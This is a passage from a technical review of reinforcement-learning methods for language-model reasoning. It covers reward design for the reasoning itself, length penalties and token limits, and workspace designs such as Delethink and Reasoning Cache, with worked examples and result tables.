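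$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: } -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that 30% of attempts reason correctly, that 80% of those get the right answer, and that 10% of the others do too. The average reward is 0.31 and $\sigma$ is about 0.46. Correct reasoning gets an average advantage of 1.06 and incorrect reasoning gets −0.45, although the reward never depends on the reasoning itself.

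Long attempts become more common in much the same way in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues. The mathematics is simple given the assumption, so the argument depends on the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The gap is wide when the answer is hard to guess. On a true-or-false question, flawed reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time, so sound reasoning has less of an advantage.

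The assumption can also fail if a base model has learned something false that happens to produce right answers, because training will then reinforce the error. Wen and colleagues suspect that something like this caused R1-Zero's mixed languages and poor readability, but they did not test the idea.

In a repeat of DAPO-Qwen-32B's training, another language model judged the reasoning. Correct reasoning became more common from early in training. After about 400 steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly nearly every time, but for the median question, only about 70% of the correct answers had reasoning that was judged correct. An outcome reward can't improve the remaining 30%, because a group of attempts that all reach the correct answer produces no advantage.

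It isn't clear how much those errors matter. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the original base model on reasoning from different stages of training. Reasoning from later stages produced better models, even when the researchers used only attempts that the judge had marked incorrect. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Llama on wrong solutions. A process reward that punished every flawed step might therefore discourage some reasoning that is useful overall.

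Outcome rewards may also help train the judges. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a solution, thinks about it and predicts whether the outcome is correct. The paper argues that if these predictions are accurate, the model's thinking must contain information about which steps are right, even without step labels. The argument fails if the model can guess the outcome from superficial features of the solution, or if the outcome depends only weakly on the steps.

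### Rewarding reasoning that makes the right answer more likely

A developer can also reward the reasoning as a whole for how much it helps. He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, propose a method called Dynamic Reasoning Efficiency Reward (DRER). They calculate the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the known right answer, once after its reasoning and once without any reasoning. The difference, $\Delta$, goes into the reward:

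$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda \tanh(\Delta)$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the usual reward for the answer and its format, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term, and $\tanh$ keeps that term between −1 and 1. If the reasoning raises the probability of a one-token answer from 20% to 60%, $\Delta$ is $\ln 3$ and the term is 0.8. If it lowers the probability from 60% to 20%, the term is −0.8. A rise from 90% to 99% gives only about 0.1. Because the term depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, a rise from 1% to 3% also gives 0.8, although the model would still almost certainly answer wrongly.

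Before training, the researchers checked that this difference tracks useful reasoning. $\Delta$ averaged 2.46, about a twelvefold increase in probability, on GSM8K questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered correctly only with reasoning. It was much smaller on questions the model answered correctly either way.

They then trained the model on LogicTree, a set of logic puzzles they built with up to eight levels of deduction. After 400 steps, average accuracy had risen from 13% to 60%. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 53% and DeepSeek-R1 44%, but neither had trained on these puzzles. In a fairer comparison, with the same model trained the same way but without DRER, He and colleagues report that DRER reached the same accuracy sooner and usually ended higher. However, DRER also reduces the advantage of unusually short or long responses, so this comparison does not isolate the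 effect of the reward for reasoning. The paper also gives two different figures for how much the model's confidence rose, 30% and 60%.

DRER needs no process reward model and no continuations. But it gives one score to the whole chain, so a useless sentence in a helpful chain is still rewarded. A chain could also score well by stating the right answer at the end of a bad argument. The method needs a known answer with fairly fixed wording, so it is poorly suited to programming, where many different programs are correct.

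### When step rewards are worth the cost

The case for step rewards seems strongest for agents, because their episodes are long, each action is a natural step, and a late reward gives little information about any one action. In *RAGEN*, the agents' reasoning faded under late rewards. The 2026 study of hidden rules by Chen, Cong and colleagues is encouraging, because rewarding one thought at a time fixed its unstable training. It also limited computation by scoring only occasional thoughts and capping the length of each continuation.

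Scoring every step would take a lot of computation. For a 30-step task, running ten continuations after each step makes 300 partial episodes, which take about as much computation as 150 complete ones. A developer could instead run 150 more ordinary attempts. If 4% of attempts succeed, these would include about six successes, which may be enough for an outcome reward to work. Continuations also require returning to the same point many times. This is easy with a simulated board, but often impossible on a live website where the agent has already placed an order.

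Scoring a step by sampling continuations doesn't help much on tasks that the model almost never completes. If ten continuations from before the step and ten from after it all fail, the step's score is zero. Training then needs another source of information, such as human labels, easier versions of the task or an exact check on intermediate results.

An exact check changes the calculation. A proof checker can verify each line of a formal proof, and a program's tests can cover its parts separately. Such checks are cheap to run and much harder to exploit than a learned judge, so it makes sense to use them wherever they exist. (A model may still collect rewards for correct lines that lead nowhere, so the final result should keep most of the weight.)

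For ordinary mathematics problems with a known answer and a reasonable success rate, more attempts are probably a better use of compute than a process reward model, though such a model can still help choose among finished answers. The case for a learned judge of the reasoning is stronger when people will rely on the reasoning itself, as with a proof that someone intends to build on. An outcome reward stops improving the reasoning once all the answers are correct, so a developer who wants sound arguments has to reward more than the answer.

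## What does limiting the length of reasoning cost?

A correct answer gets the same outcome reward whether the model used 3,000 tokens or 14,000, although the longer attempt costs more to generate and makes the user wait longer. Developers therefore have good reason to want shorter reasoning, but limiting its length risks removing steps the model needs.

### Why reasoning gets longer

One cause is that longer attempts sometimes succeed more often, as they did in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues. This can also happen when a model checks its work or tries a second approach.

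Another cause is an unintended effect of the training objective. GRPO divides by response length, which reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers and, as Liu and colleagues point out, increases the reward per token for short correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* notes that, as a result, training only on correct attempts favors shorter responses, while training only on wrong attempts favors longer ones.

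Liu and colleagues also found the division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it. Some researchers had reproduced R1-Zero's growing responses using PPO software with the same bias, so switching from GRPO to PPO did not rule out the bias as a cause of the growth.

When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, its responses kept getting longer even after its reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO, which removes two divisions from GRPO, largely eliminated this late growth. Length still rose with the reward earlier in training, so the bias from those divisions explains only part of the growth.

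### What happened when R1-Zero got more room

The simplest control is a hard limit at which the model must stop writing, and an unfinished attempt gets no reward. R1-Zero's score and response length both jumped when its developers raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, though *DeepSeek-R1* shows the jumps only on a graph and doesn't state their size.

The jump was probably too sudden to come from learning, because a single update changes a model only slightly. More likely, some attempts had been running out of tokens before they reached an answer and could now finish. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a limit that is too short harms training by giving zero reward to valid reasoning, which the update then discourages. Without a second run that kept the old limit, it is hard to say how much the longer limit added to R1-Zero's final score.

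Other developers raise the limit in stages. DeepScaleR went from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and its performance improved each time. A high limit doesn't always lead to very long responses. DAPO allowed 16,000 tokens, but its responses settled at around 5,000.

### A penalty relative to other correct answers

A length penalty lets the model finish but pays less for long answers. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each correct attempt with the other correct attempts at the same question. The reward for an attempt of $L$ tokens is

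$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \left(1 - \alpha\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct attempts. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ (at least 0 and less than 1) sets the strength of the penalty. The reward for a wrong answer is always 0, so even a very long correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

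Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.2 and that the correct attempts average 4,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens is one standard deviation below the mean. Since $\sigma(-1)$ is 0.27, its reward is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.27 = 0.95$. For a correct answer of 5,000 tokens, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73 and the reward is 0.85.

Arora and Zanette calculate an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts. With four attempts at each question, this gives:

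| Attempts at the question | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short and one long correct, two wrong | 0.66 | 0.54 | −0.60 |
| Two short and two long, all correct | 0.06 | −0.06 | none |

Training reinforces the long correct answer to the harder question almost as strongly as the short one, but it discourages long answers to the easier question because the answers there differ only in length.

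GRPO's division by the standard deviation would upset this balance. In the second row, it would make the advantages 1 and −1, no matter how small $\alpha$ was. When Arora and Zanette tried it, response length and accuracy both fell sharply.

They applied their method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating R1. Training took only 100 steps, with 3,200 problems.

| Benchmark | $\alpha$ | Average tokens | Loss of accuracy |
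|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.1 | 4,000 → 2,800 | 1% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.2 | 14,000 → 9,000 | 2% |

The penalty caused only part of this saving, since responses also got shorter in a run without a length penalty ($\alpha = 0$). On the AIME, the penalized model used 22% fewer tokens than the unpenalized one. If that figure refers to the 7B model, reinforcement learning without the penalty had already cut the average to about 11,500 tokens, a reduction that accounts for half of the saving. On GSM8K's easier school problems, the penalized model used 77% fewer tokens than the unpenalized one.

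The strongest penalty, with $\alpha$ at 0.4, cost more accuracy. Arora and Zanette think it shortened the responses faster than the model could adapt.

They also tried simpler methods. Fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct answers worked less well than cutting off the original model's output at a token limit.

### A target length, or a floor under accuracy

With a length penalty, developers choose how strongly to discourage long responses but can't tell in advance how long the responses will be. They can instead put a target in the prompt, such as "think for 2,000 tokens", and lower the reward according to how far the response misses it. If training works, the user can then choose a different length for each question. L1, a method from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), takes this approach.

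Developers can also decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose and shorten the reasoning as far as that allows. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, do this by comparing the model with a frozen copy of its original self:

1. Both models answer the same batch of questions.
2. If the model in training is less accurate than the frozen copy by more than a small margin, the update rewards only correct answers.
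3. Otherwise, the update only shortens the responses.
4. Once the responses stop getting shorter, a second stage reverses the roles, improving accuracy while keeping length near the level already reached.

| Model and tests | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K and MATH-500 | 84.8% → 85.4% | 3,428 → 2,499 |
| The same model, four other mathematics tests | 50.8% → 52.4% | 9,895 → 8,786 |
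| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% → 63.0% | 2,473 → 1,361 |

The smaller model lost no accuracy on average, but Qwen3-4B lost almost three points as its responses became 45% shorter. The safeguard applies to batches of training questions and allows a margin, so it can't guarantee accuracy on a test.

An average can also hide losses on individual questions. Among the GSM8K questions on which the smaller model's responses got shorter, its accuracy fell on 20% and rose on 24%. With ThinkPrune, which trains the model under a strict token limit, accuracy fell on 34% of such questions and rose on 20%.

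Some of the lost text was probably repetition. Wu and colleagues ran the GSM8K responses through a file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text the most. The original model's responses shrank to 36% of their size, and the trained model's to 42%.

L1, one of the comparison methods, averaged 86.0% accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 with 3,582 tokens, slightly more than the original model used. This token count is weak evidence of how well L1 controls length, because it depends on the target lengths L1 is given.

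### When a penalty removes useful reasoning

A badly designed length penalty can reward a model for becoming less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B in which a correct answer earned 1 point and every token deducted 0.005, whether the answer was right or wrong. After 50 steps, the average GSM8K response had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

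The model had improved as measured by its own reward. At first, its average reward would have been 0.147, which is 0.539 for correct answers minus a length penalty of 0.392. After training, it would have been 0.209, which is 0.356 minus 0.147. The penalty per token was too large. In Arora and Zanette's formula, by contrast, a wrong answer gets no extra reward for being short.

The collapse can be much larger in a model that reasons at length. With the harshest reward setting in *ExpThink* (2026), responses fell from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 steps, and the score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, fell from about 55% to below 35%. With a more lenient setting, the same model's responses fell to about 2,600 tokens over 364 steps, while its score rose above 65%.

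*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) offers a reason why a penalty helps at first and harms later. It tracks whether longer attempts at a question are more or less likely to be correct during training. Early on, they are less likely to be correct, so favoring shorter attempts also favors correct ones. As the penalty continues, this relationship weakens, and training starts to remove reasoning that the model needs. A stronger penalty also lowers accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

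Several developers therefore make the length penalty depend on accuracy. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Short-RL applies the penalty only to correct answers or turns it off when a batch's accuracy drops, and Light-R1 limits the reward for brevity to prevent a collapse early in training.

### Is there a best length?

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 has a "sweet spot" of reasoning length for each mathematics problem, beyond which its accuracy is much lower. This doesn't show that extra reasoning causes mistakes, because R1 may write more when an attempt is already going wrong.

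Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, provide better evidence because they changed the length through training. They trained many copies of three models with different length penalties but otherwise matched setups. Accuracy often rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The best penalized copy of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME using about 6,600 tokens, while the copy trained without a penalty scored 19.5% using more than 12,000.

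The pattern also appeared in programming, but it wasn't universal. The Qwen3-1.7B copy without a penalty did as well as the best penalized copy, or slightly better.

The long reasoning was still doing something useful. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. This measure, mode accuracy, kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy fell. The individual answers had become more scattered around a more reliable favorite. For example, suppose two models answer each of three problems ten times:

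| | Correct answers, problem A | Problem B | Problem C | Ordinary accuracy | Mode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 9 | 9 | 1 | 63% | 67% |
| Longer reasoning | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60% | 100% |

The model with longer reasoning is less likely to be right on a single attempt, but its most common answer is correct for all three problems. The best length therefore depends partly on whether a developer plans to use one answer or a vote among several.

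Truncation may also have contributed to the scatter. Training cut off responses at about 16,000 tokens, not far above the average of 12,000. If the tests used a similar limit, some of the longest attempts would have ended without an answer.

The number of tokens a model uses also depends on the difficulty of the problem. Before any shortening, the small model in Wu and colleagues' experiment used about 1,400 tokens per problem on school-leaving mathematics and 14,000 on the AIME. ALP, one of the penalties that Nohara and colleagues tested, adjusts for difficulty by multiplying the penalty on each token by the share of attempts that are correct. With 16 attempts per question, the penalty per token is 15 times as large on a question the model solves 15 times as on one it solves once.

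A token budget that suits one model may also be too tight for a weaker one. Before Arora and Zanette trained them, the 7B model scored about 93% on MATH-500 with 4,000 tokens, while the 1.5B model scored 84.5% with 5,200.

### Limiting an agent's reasoning

An agent reasons before every action, so unnecessary text accumulates over the turns. *T2PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text also destabilizes training, because it adds noise when the reward arrives only at the end. The method uses the model's uncertainty to determine when to end the reasoning.

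At each token, T2PO measures the model's uncertainty from how widely its probabilities are spread and how likely its top choices are. Once the reasoning passes a minimum length, T2PO ends it if the average token-to-token change in uncertainty over a short window falls below a threshold. The model then writes its action. T2PO also compares each turn's average uncertainty with that of the previous turn. If the two hardly differ, it discards the new turn and has the model try again, up to a set number of times.

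The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B in the simulated shop WebShop. The baseline is GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares individual turns.

| Control on reasoning | WebShop success |
|---|---|
| None (GiGPO) | 73.8% |
| Reward for shorter responses | 65.9% |
| Cold start on short reasoning | 71.3% |
| Fixed limit on thinking | 79.2% |
| T2PO | 81.6% |
| T2PO without early stopping | 73.3% |
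| T2PO without repeated turns | 63.7% |

The length reward did worst of the alternative controls, scoring eight points below the baseline. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it rewards brevity uniformly, which suppresses useful reasoning as well as unhelpful reasoning. The fixed limit achieved most of T2PO's gain with a much simpler rule.

The last two rows make it harder to say why T2PO works. Early stopping without repeated turns was ten points worse than the baseline, which has neither, and repeated turns without early stopping added nothing. So the benefit seems to depend on combining them, and stopping an agent's reasoning early may hurt performance if the agent can't retry an unproductive turn. Part of the difference could be chance, since GiGPO's result varied by about three points between runs.

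T2PO also raised success on ALFWorld's household tasks from 80.5% to 90.2%. In training, agents using it needed about 25% fewer turns to finish a task.

### Does it matter when the penalty starts?

A length penalty might do more damage early in training, before the model can reason reliably. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and the model can either guess, which is right half the time, or work the answer out at length, which incurs a 0.2-point penalty. Early in training, working it out succeeds 60% of the time and earns an average of 0.4 points after the penalty. Guessing earns 0.5, so training favors the guess. Later, when working it out succeeds 95% of the time, it earns 0.75, and the penalty can only encourage the model to do it in fewer tokens. But a model that has learned to guess may never get enough practice at reasoning to reach that stage.

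A related argument in *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) is that a model that maximizes accuracy minus a fixed penalty per token stops lengthening its reasoning when another token would add less accuracy than the penalty subtracts. Accuracy is still rising at that point, so the model ends up less accurate than it could be. The paper proposes rewarding length at first, then switching to a penalty that grows over time. It reports that this often gives similar or higher accuracy with responses of equal or shorter length.

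However, the mathematical argument applies to a fixed penalty at any time, so it doesn't show that an early penalty is worse. It also treats accuracy as a function of length alone. Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty doesn't reduce accuracy for an idealized model, which can learn to give the shortest correct answer to each question. Real models fall between these two cases, because some of their long answers contain padding and others contain work they can't yet do more briefly.

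*DeepCompress* (2025) provides more direct evidence about early pressure to shorten reasoning. With a fixed length penalty, the model's output showed little variety throughout training, while with a fixed length bonus, the output was longer and more varied, and the model became better at mathematics. An adaptive version let responses grow during an initial exploration period and then shortened them. This supports letting reasoning grow first, but the experiment changed the direction of the length reward as well as its timing.

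*Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) uses the reverse order, shortening the reasoning first and letting the model explore afterwards, because doing both at once pulls training in opposite directions. The second stage of Wu and colleagues' method does something similar. The full method reached 85.4% accuracy with 2,499 tokens, compared with 84.5% and 2,550 tokens for a version trained for the same number of steps on the first stage alone.

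Their model had already learned long reasoning from R1, though, so the first stage shortened existing strategies. A base model that starts reinforcement learning under a length penalty may never develop them. This difference in starting points could explain why both orders seem to work.

A cleaner experiment would train copies of one base model, applying the same length penalty from the start, from halfway through, or not at all. All the copies would then train for a while without a penalty. If the copies penalized from the start caught up, the penalty had only delayed their learning. If they stayed behind, it had prevented them from finding strategies that the others kept. Until someone settles this, a late penalty is safer for a base model, because developers can shorten a working strategy afterwards but can't reward one that the model never tries.

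## Does prescribing the form of the reasoning help?

A length penalty limits how much a model writes without prescribing how it reasons. Developers can also prescribe reasoning steps, for example by making the model plan first, work backwards from the answer or retrace its steps after a mistake. Alternatively, they can leave the steps to the model and design its workspace, which is the text it can see as it reasons and the text it carries forward. Prescribing steps has so far brought gains that are modest or hard to interpret. The evidence for workspace designs is stronger, and these designs let small models reason usefully for much longer than they did in training.

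### Steering a model toward chosen patterns

Gandhi and colleagues used examples to teach Llama useful reasoning habits before reinforcement learning. Ctrl-R, the method in *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026), instead makes such habits appear during reinforcement learning. Its developers chose five patterns for language models and defined each by a few phrases.

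| Pattern | Some phrases that count |
|---|---|
| Working backwards | "working backwards", "thinking in reverse" |
| Backtracking | "let me go back", "try another way" |
| Generalizing from small cases | "try a small example", "look for a pattern" |
| Considering an alternative | "what if I", "imagine if I" |
| Noticing overthinking | "overcomplicating", "going in circles" |

For each training attempt, Ctrl-R samples one pattern and then steers the writing toward it:

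1. The model calculates its usual probability for each possible next token.
2. A second, much simpler model estimates how likely the attempt is to contain one of the phrases eventually if it continues with that token.
3. Ctrl-R multiplies the two numbers, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and samples a token.
4. Once one of the phrases has appeared, the model goes back to sampling normally.

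The simpler model is a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model's text. The imitation is rough, but the hidden Markov model's structure makes it possible to add up the probabilities of all continuations, which would be infeasible with the language model itself.

Suppose the model would continue with "So" 20% of the time and "Working" 1% of the time, and that the estimated chance of a working-backwards phrase is 3% after "So" and 60% after "Working". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.6% in both cases, so "Working" goes from being a twentieth as likely as "So" to being equally likely.

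#### Correcting the update

The steered attempts contain the chosen patterns far more often than the model's own attempts would, so training on them directly would distort the update. Ctrl-R measures the distortion for each attempt with a weight:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model would have given each token without steering, and $\mu$ is the probability after steering. If steering made an attempt 1,000 times as likely, $w$ is 0.001. Multiplying the attempt's update by $w$ cancels the steering on average. But cancelling it fully also removes most of the influence of the unusual attempts that the steering was meant to produce. Ctrl-R therefore multiplies by $w^\beta$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.

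| How much likelier steering made the attempt | No correction ($\beta = 0$) | Partial ($\beta = 0.2$) | Full ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 10 million times | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0000001 |

The developers compared attempts with different weights. Those with a weight above 0.1 resembled the model's normal reasoning and were the most accurate, but they varied little. Those between a millionth and 0.1 mostly used the patterns sensibly. Below a millionth, the steering often forced in phrases that made no sense. For example, one attempt at a triangle problem met the backtracking requirement with "Going back to the soldiers whose chests". A large share of the attempts had weights this low, which explains why training without any correction went badly.

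#### What the steering gained

The developers trained two Qwen3 base models normally for 960 steps, then continued to step 1,600 with each method. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method from step 960 | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 32.6 | 54.9 |
| Hints in words | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Bonus for using a pattern in a correct answer | 32.9 | 55.3 |
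| Ctrl-R, partial correction | 33.9 | 56.3 |
| Ctrl-R, no correction | 31.8 | |
| Ctrl-R, full correction | 32.5 | |

A gain of 1.3 or 1.4 points is small, and nearly half of the 8B model's total gain comes from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The developers report each method's best score on each benchmark during training, so lucky fluctuations can raise the results. They also dropped a penalty for overlong responses from the Ctrl-R runs because garbled attempts kept reaching the token limit. That change probably doesn't explain the gain, since the Ctrl-R versions with no correction and with full correction presumably lacked the penalty too and still scored below ordinary training.

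The bonus for using patterns made phrases about overthinking very common without meaningfully improving the answers that used them. Working backwards stayed rare because the model hardly ever tried it and so hardly ever received the bonus. Ctrl-R instead gets the model to try each pattern and scores the result with the ordinary reward. On MATH-500, with no steering after training, the Ctrl-R model still worked backwards, backtracked and tried small cases more often than the ordinary model, and its answers containing these patterns were also more accurate.

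Ctrl-R also raised the average of a 7-billion-parameter vision model from 44.6 to 47.2 on six benchmarks, though simple hints reached 46.5.

### Prescribed actions in a search agent

In Ctrl-R, the prescription ends with training, but the agent in *AGENTICRAG-R1* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps its prescribed actions afterward. It answers questions that take several searches of Wikipedia, and it labels everything it does as one of six actions: plan, think, search, summarize, backtrack or conclude.

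The agent keeps its plans, thoughts and search results in a stack, adding each new entry to the top. To summarize, it replaces recent entries with a shorter version. To backtrack, it replaces one or more entries that seem wrong with a revised one.

The reward covers the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Each correctly formatted action adds to it, and a large judge model scores how relevant each search was and how useful each summary or backtrack was. A cap on the total step reward stops the agent from increasing its reward indefinitely by taking more actions.

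Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for 300 steps and tested versions without some of the actions. The score is the average F1 over seven benchmarks. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference.

| Version | Average F1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| All six actions | 33.55% | |
| No planning | 31.60% | −1.95 |
| No summarizing | 30.50% | −3.05 |
| No backtracking | 29.70% | −3.85 |
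| Neither summarizing nor backtracking | 27.37% | −6.18 |

These drops show that the actions matter within this system. The table doesn't compare the system with a model that reasons freely, because every version in it still has a fixed set of actions, a stack and a judge. If a model trains with backtracking and then loses it, the drop partly measures how much the model came to depend on it. A model that never had backtracking might have learned to note and correct its mistakes in ordinary thoughts.

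Removing an action also removes the reward attached to it, and that reward seems to account for much of the benefit. When the researchers kept summarizing and backtracking but stopped scoring them, average F1 fell to 24.39%, three points lower than without the two actions. So the actions helped only when a larger model scored how well the agent used them. A free-reasoning model could receive that kind of feedback too.

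Training also limited the agent to a context of 4,096 tokens and ten steps per question. Summaries are bound to help when the context is this short, and they could help much less in a model with a longer one.

#### A freer agent catches up with size

Search-R1 is the baseline closest to free reasoning. Its reasoning between searches can take any form, and it gets a reward only for the final answer. The researchers trained it on the same set of questions.

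| Size of Qwen2.5 | Search-R1 | AgenticRag-R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 16.7% | 27.6% | 10.9 |
| 3B | 30.2% | 33.6% | 3.4 |
| 7B | 34.1% | 36.6% | 2.5 |

(The paper prints an average of 26.94% for the 7B Search-R1, but the seven scores beside it average 34.1%, which is the figure used here.)

The prescribed actions helped the smallest model most, and their advantage shrank as model size increased. This is consistent with the Bitter Lesson, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The comparison also doesn't hold compute constant. Judging the memory actions alone took about 3.5 to 4 million input tokens per training run, while Search-R1 needed no judge.

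AgenticRag-R1 may also need more steps to show its advantage. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, Search-R1 scored 37.1% with a limit of ten steps. AgenticRag-R1 scored 10.0% with that limit and 35.5% with 30 steps, and its scores fluctuated at limits in between. A fair test would give a copy of the model that reasons freely the same total compute and context, and a judge's feedback on its reasoning.

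### Resetting the context with Delethink

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) designed Delethink to reduce the compute needed for long reasoning, without prescribing any mental operations. In a normal transformer, each new token attends to all the text before it, so doubling the length of the reasoning roughly quadruples the compute needed for attention. Delethink regularly deletes most of the earlier reasoning, so the model never has much text to attend to.

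In the main experiment, it works like this:

1. The model reads the question and reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, Delethink clears the context.
3. The new context contains the question, the first hundred tokens of the original reasoning (which often include a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens the model wrote.
4. The model continues for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the cycle repeats.

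One chunk of 8,000 tokens and four of 4,000 give a total of 24,000, but the model's context never holds more than about 8,000 at a time. The researchers call this forced reliance on a small state Markovian thinking, after the Markov property, which holds when the future depends only on the current state.

Training makes the model more likely to restate important results shortly before a reset, even though it is not told to write a summary there. The reward depends on the final answer, and the update applies it to every chunk. An attempt that restates an important result before a reset is more likely to succeed because later chunks can use that result. The update therefore reinforces such restatements, in whatever form proves useful.

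#### Scores and costs

Aghajohari and colleagues used Delethink to train a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 for 1,000 steps on about 40,000 competition problems. They trained a second copy with the usual growing context and the same limit of 24,000 tokens. The Delethink copy scored higher on the mathematics competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and matched or slightly beat the second copy on science questions and programming. A third copy, with the usual context but only 8,000 tokens in total, did about 5.5% worse than the Delethink copy, so the later chunks helped.

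At this length, the savings are modest. They grow quickly as the reasoning gets longer.

| Measure | Growing context | Delethink |
|---|---|---|
| Time per training step, 24,000-token limit | 248.5 seconds | 215 seconds |
| Tokens per second on each processor | 6,000 | 8,500 |
| Estimated training cost if reasoning averages 96,000 tokens | 27 H100-months | 7 H100-months |

An H100-month is one NVIDIA H100 processor running for a month. Below about 32,000 tokens, part of the training step can be slower with Delethink because the model must process the carried-over text again.

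The bigger difference appeared when the researchers let the trained models reason past their training limit. The copy with a growing context stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens. Delethink kept improving up to 128,000, and some AIME problems took it as many as 140,000 tokens to solve. The plateau isn't surprising, because the copy with a growing context had never earned a reward for an answer beyond 24,000 tokens. Delethink's chunks past the training limit, however, are much like the ones within it.

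The researchers then raised the training limit to 96,000 tokens and continued for 150 steps on harder problems. The model reached 49% on the 2024 AIME, with solutions that averaged 36,000 tokens. They did not train a matching model with a growing context at that length, so the figure of 27 H100-months for that training is an estimate.

#### Where forgetting hurts

Some of this ability existed before the training. When the researchers applied the resets to existing reasoning models without further training, the models recovered most of their usual performance. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 161 problems on a graduate-level science test, compared with 159 when it had access to all of its reasoning. People may also restate the results they still need when they write out their reasoning, and the researchers suggest that models learned this in pretraining.

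Crosswords are harder to solve this way because the solver needs every word found so far, and the researchers chose them to make the method fail. The resets made little difference on 7 × 7 grids, but performance fell on 14 × 14 grids, since words drop out of the context unless the model keeps copying them. The models were untrained, and training might teach them to copy the whole grid before each reset, but it couldn't help on a task whose essential notes don't fit in the carried text.

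Chunk size also matters for mathematics. The small model did almost as well when trained with chunks of 4,000 tokens as with chunks of 8,000. With chunks of 2,000, it improved on its starting point but did worse than with the larger chunks throughout training.

### Carrying a summary between rounds

Delethink keeps the most recent text, whatever it contains. In *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the model instead writes a summary for its own later use. In each round, it reasons about the problem for up to 16,000 tokens with the previous summary in view, then writes a new summary of up to about 2,000 tokens from that reasoning and the previous summary. The full reasoning is then discarded. The answer from the last round is the final answer.

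This works because models are often better at improving on a summary of an earlier attempt than at solving the problem from scratch. They most often used the summary to check the earlier result, and in other rounds they tried a different strategy or repeated the same one.

#### Training on short rounds

An attempt of 12 rounds can use 192,000 tokens, which would be very expensive to generate for every update. Wu and colleagues avoid this by training on one round at a time:

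1. For each problem, the model runs three rounds and produces a summary in each.
2. The researchers pick two of the summaries at random.
3. The model writes eight new attempts from each summary, and each attempt gets a reward for its final answer.
4. GRPO updates the model.

Most of this model's attempts finish within 16,000 tokens, so nearly every round has an answer to check. The researchers also save the summaries. In later passes through the data, the model starts from a saved summary and runs three more rounds, so it trains on later rounds without repeating the earlier ones.

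They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on about 5,700 mathematics problems and later added some harder ones. The table compares the trained model with the original and a copy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The last three rows show results from 12 rounds on the first two benchmarks and 16 on the others. FrontierScience contains olympiad-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

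| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one attempt | 46.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary training, one attempt | 54.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen's own 4B thinking model, one attempt | 81.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 25.7 |
| Original, with rounds | 59.4 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
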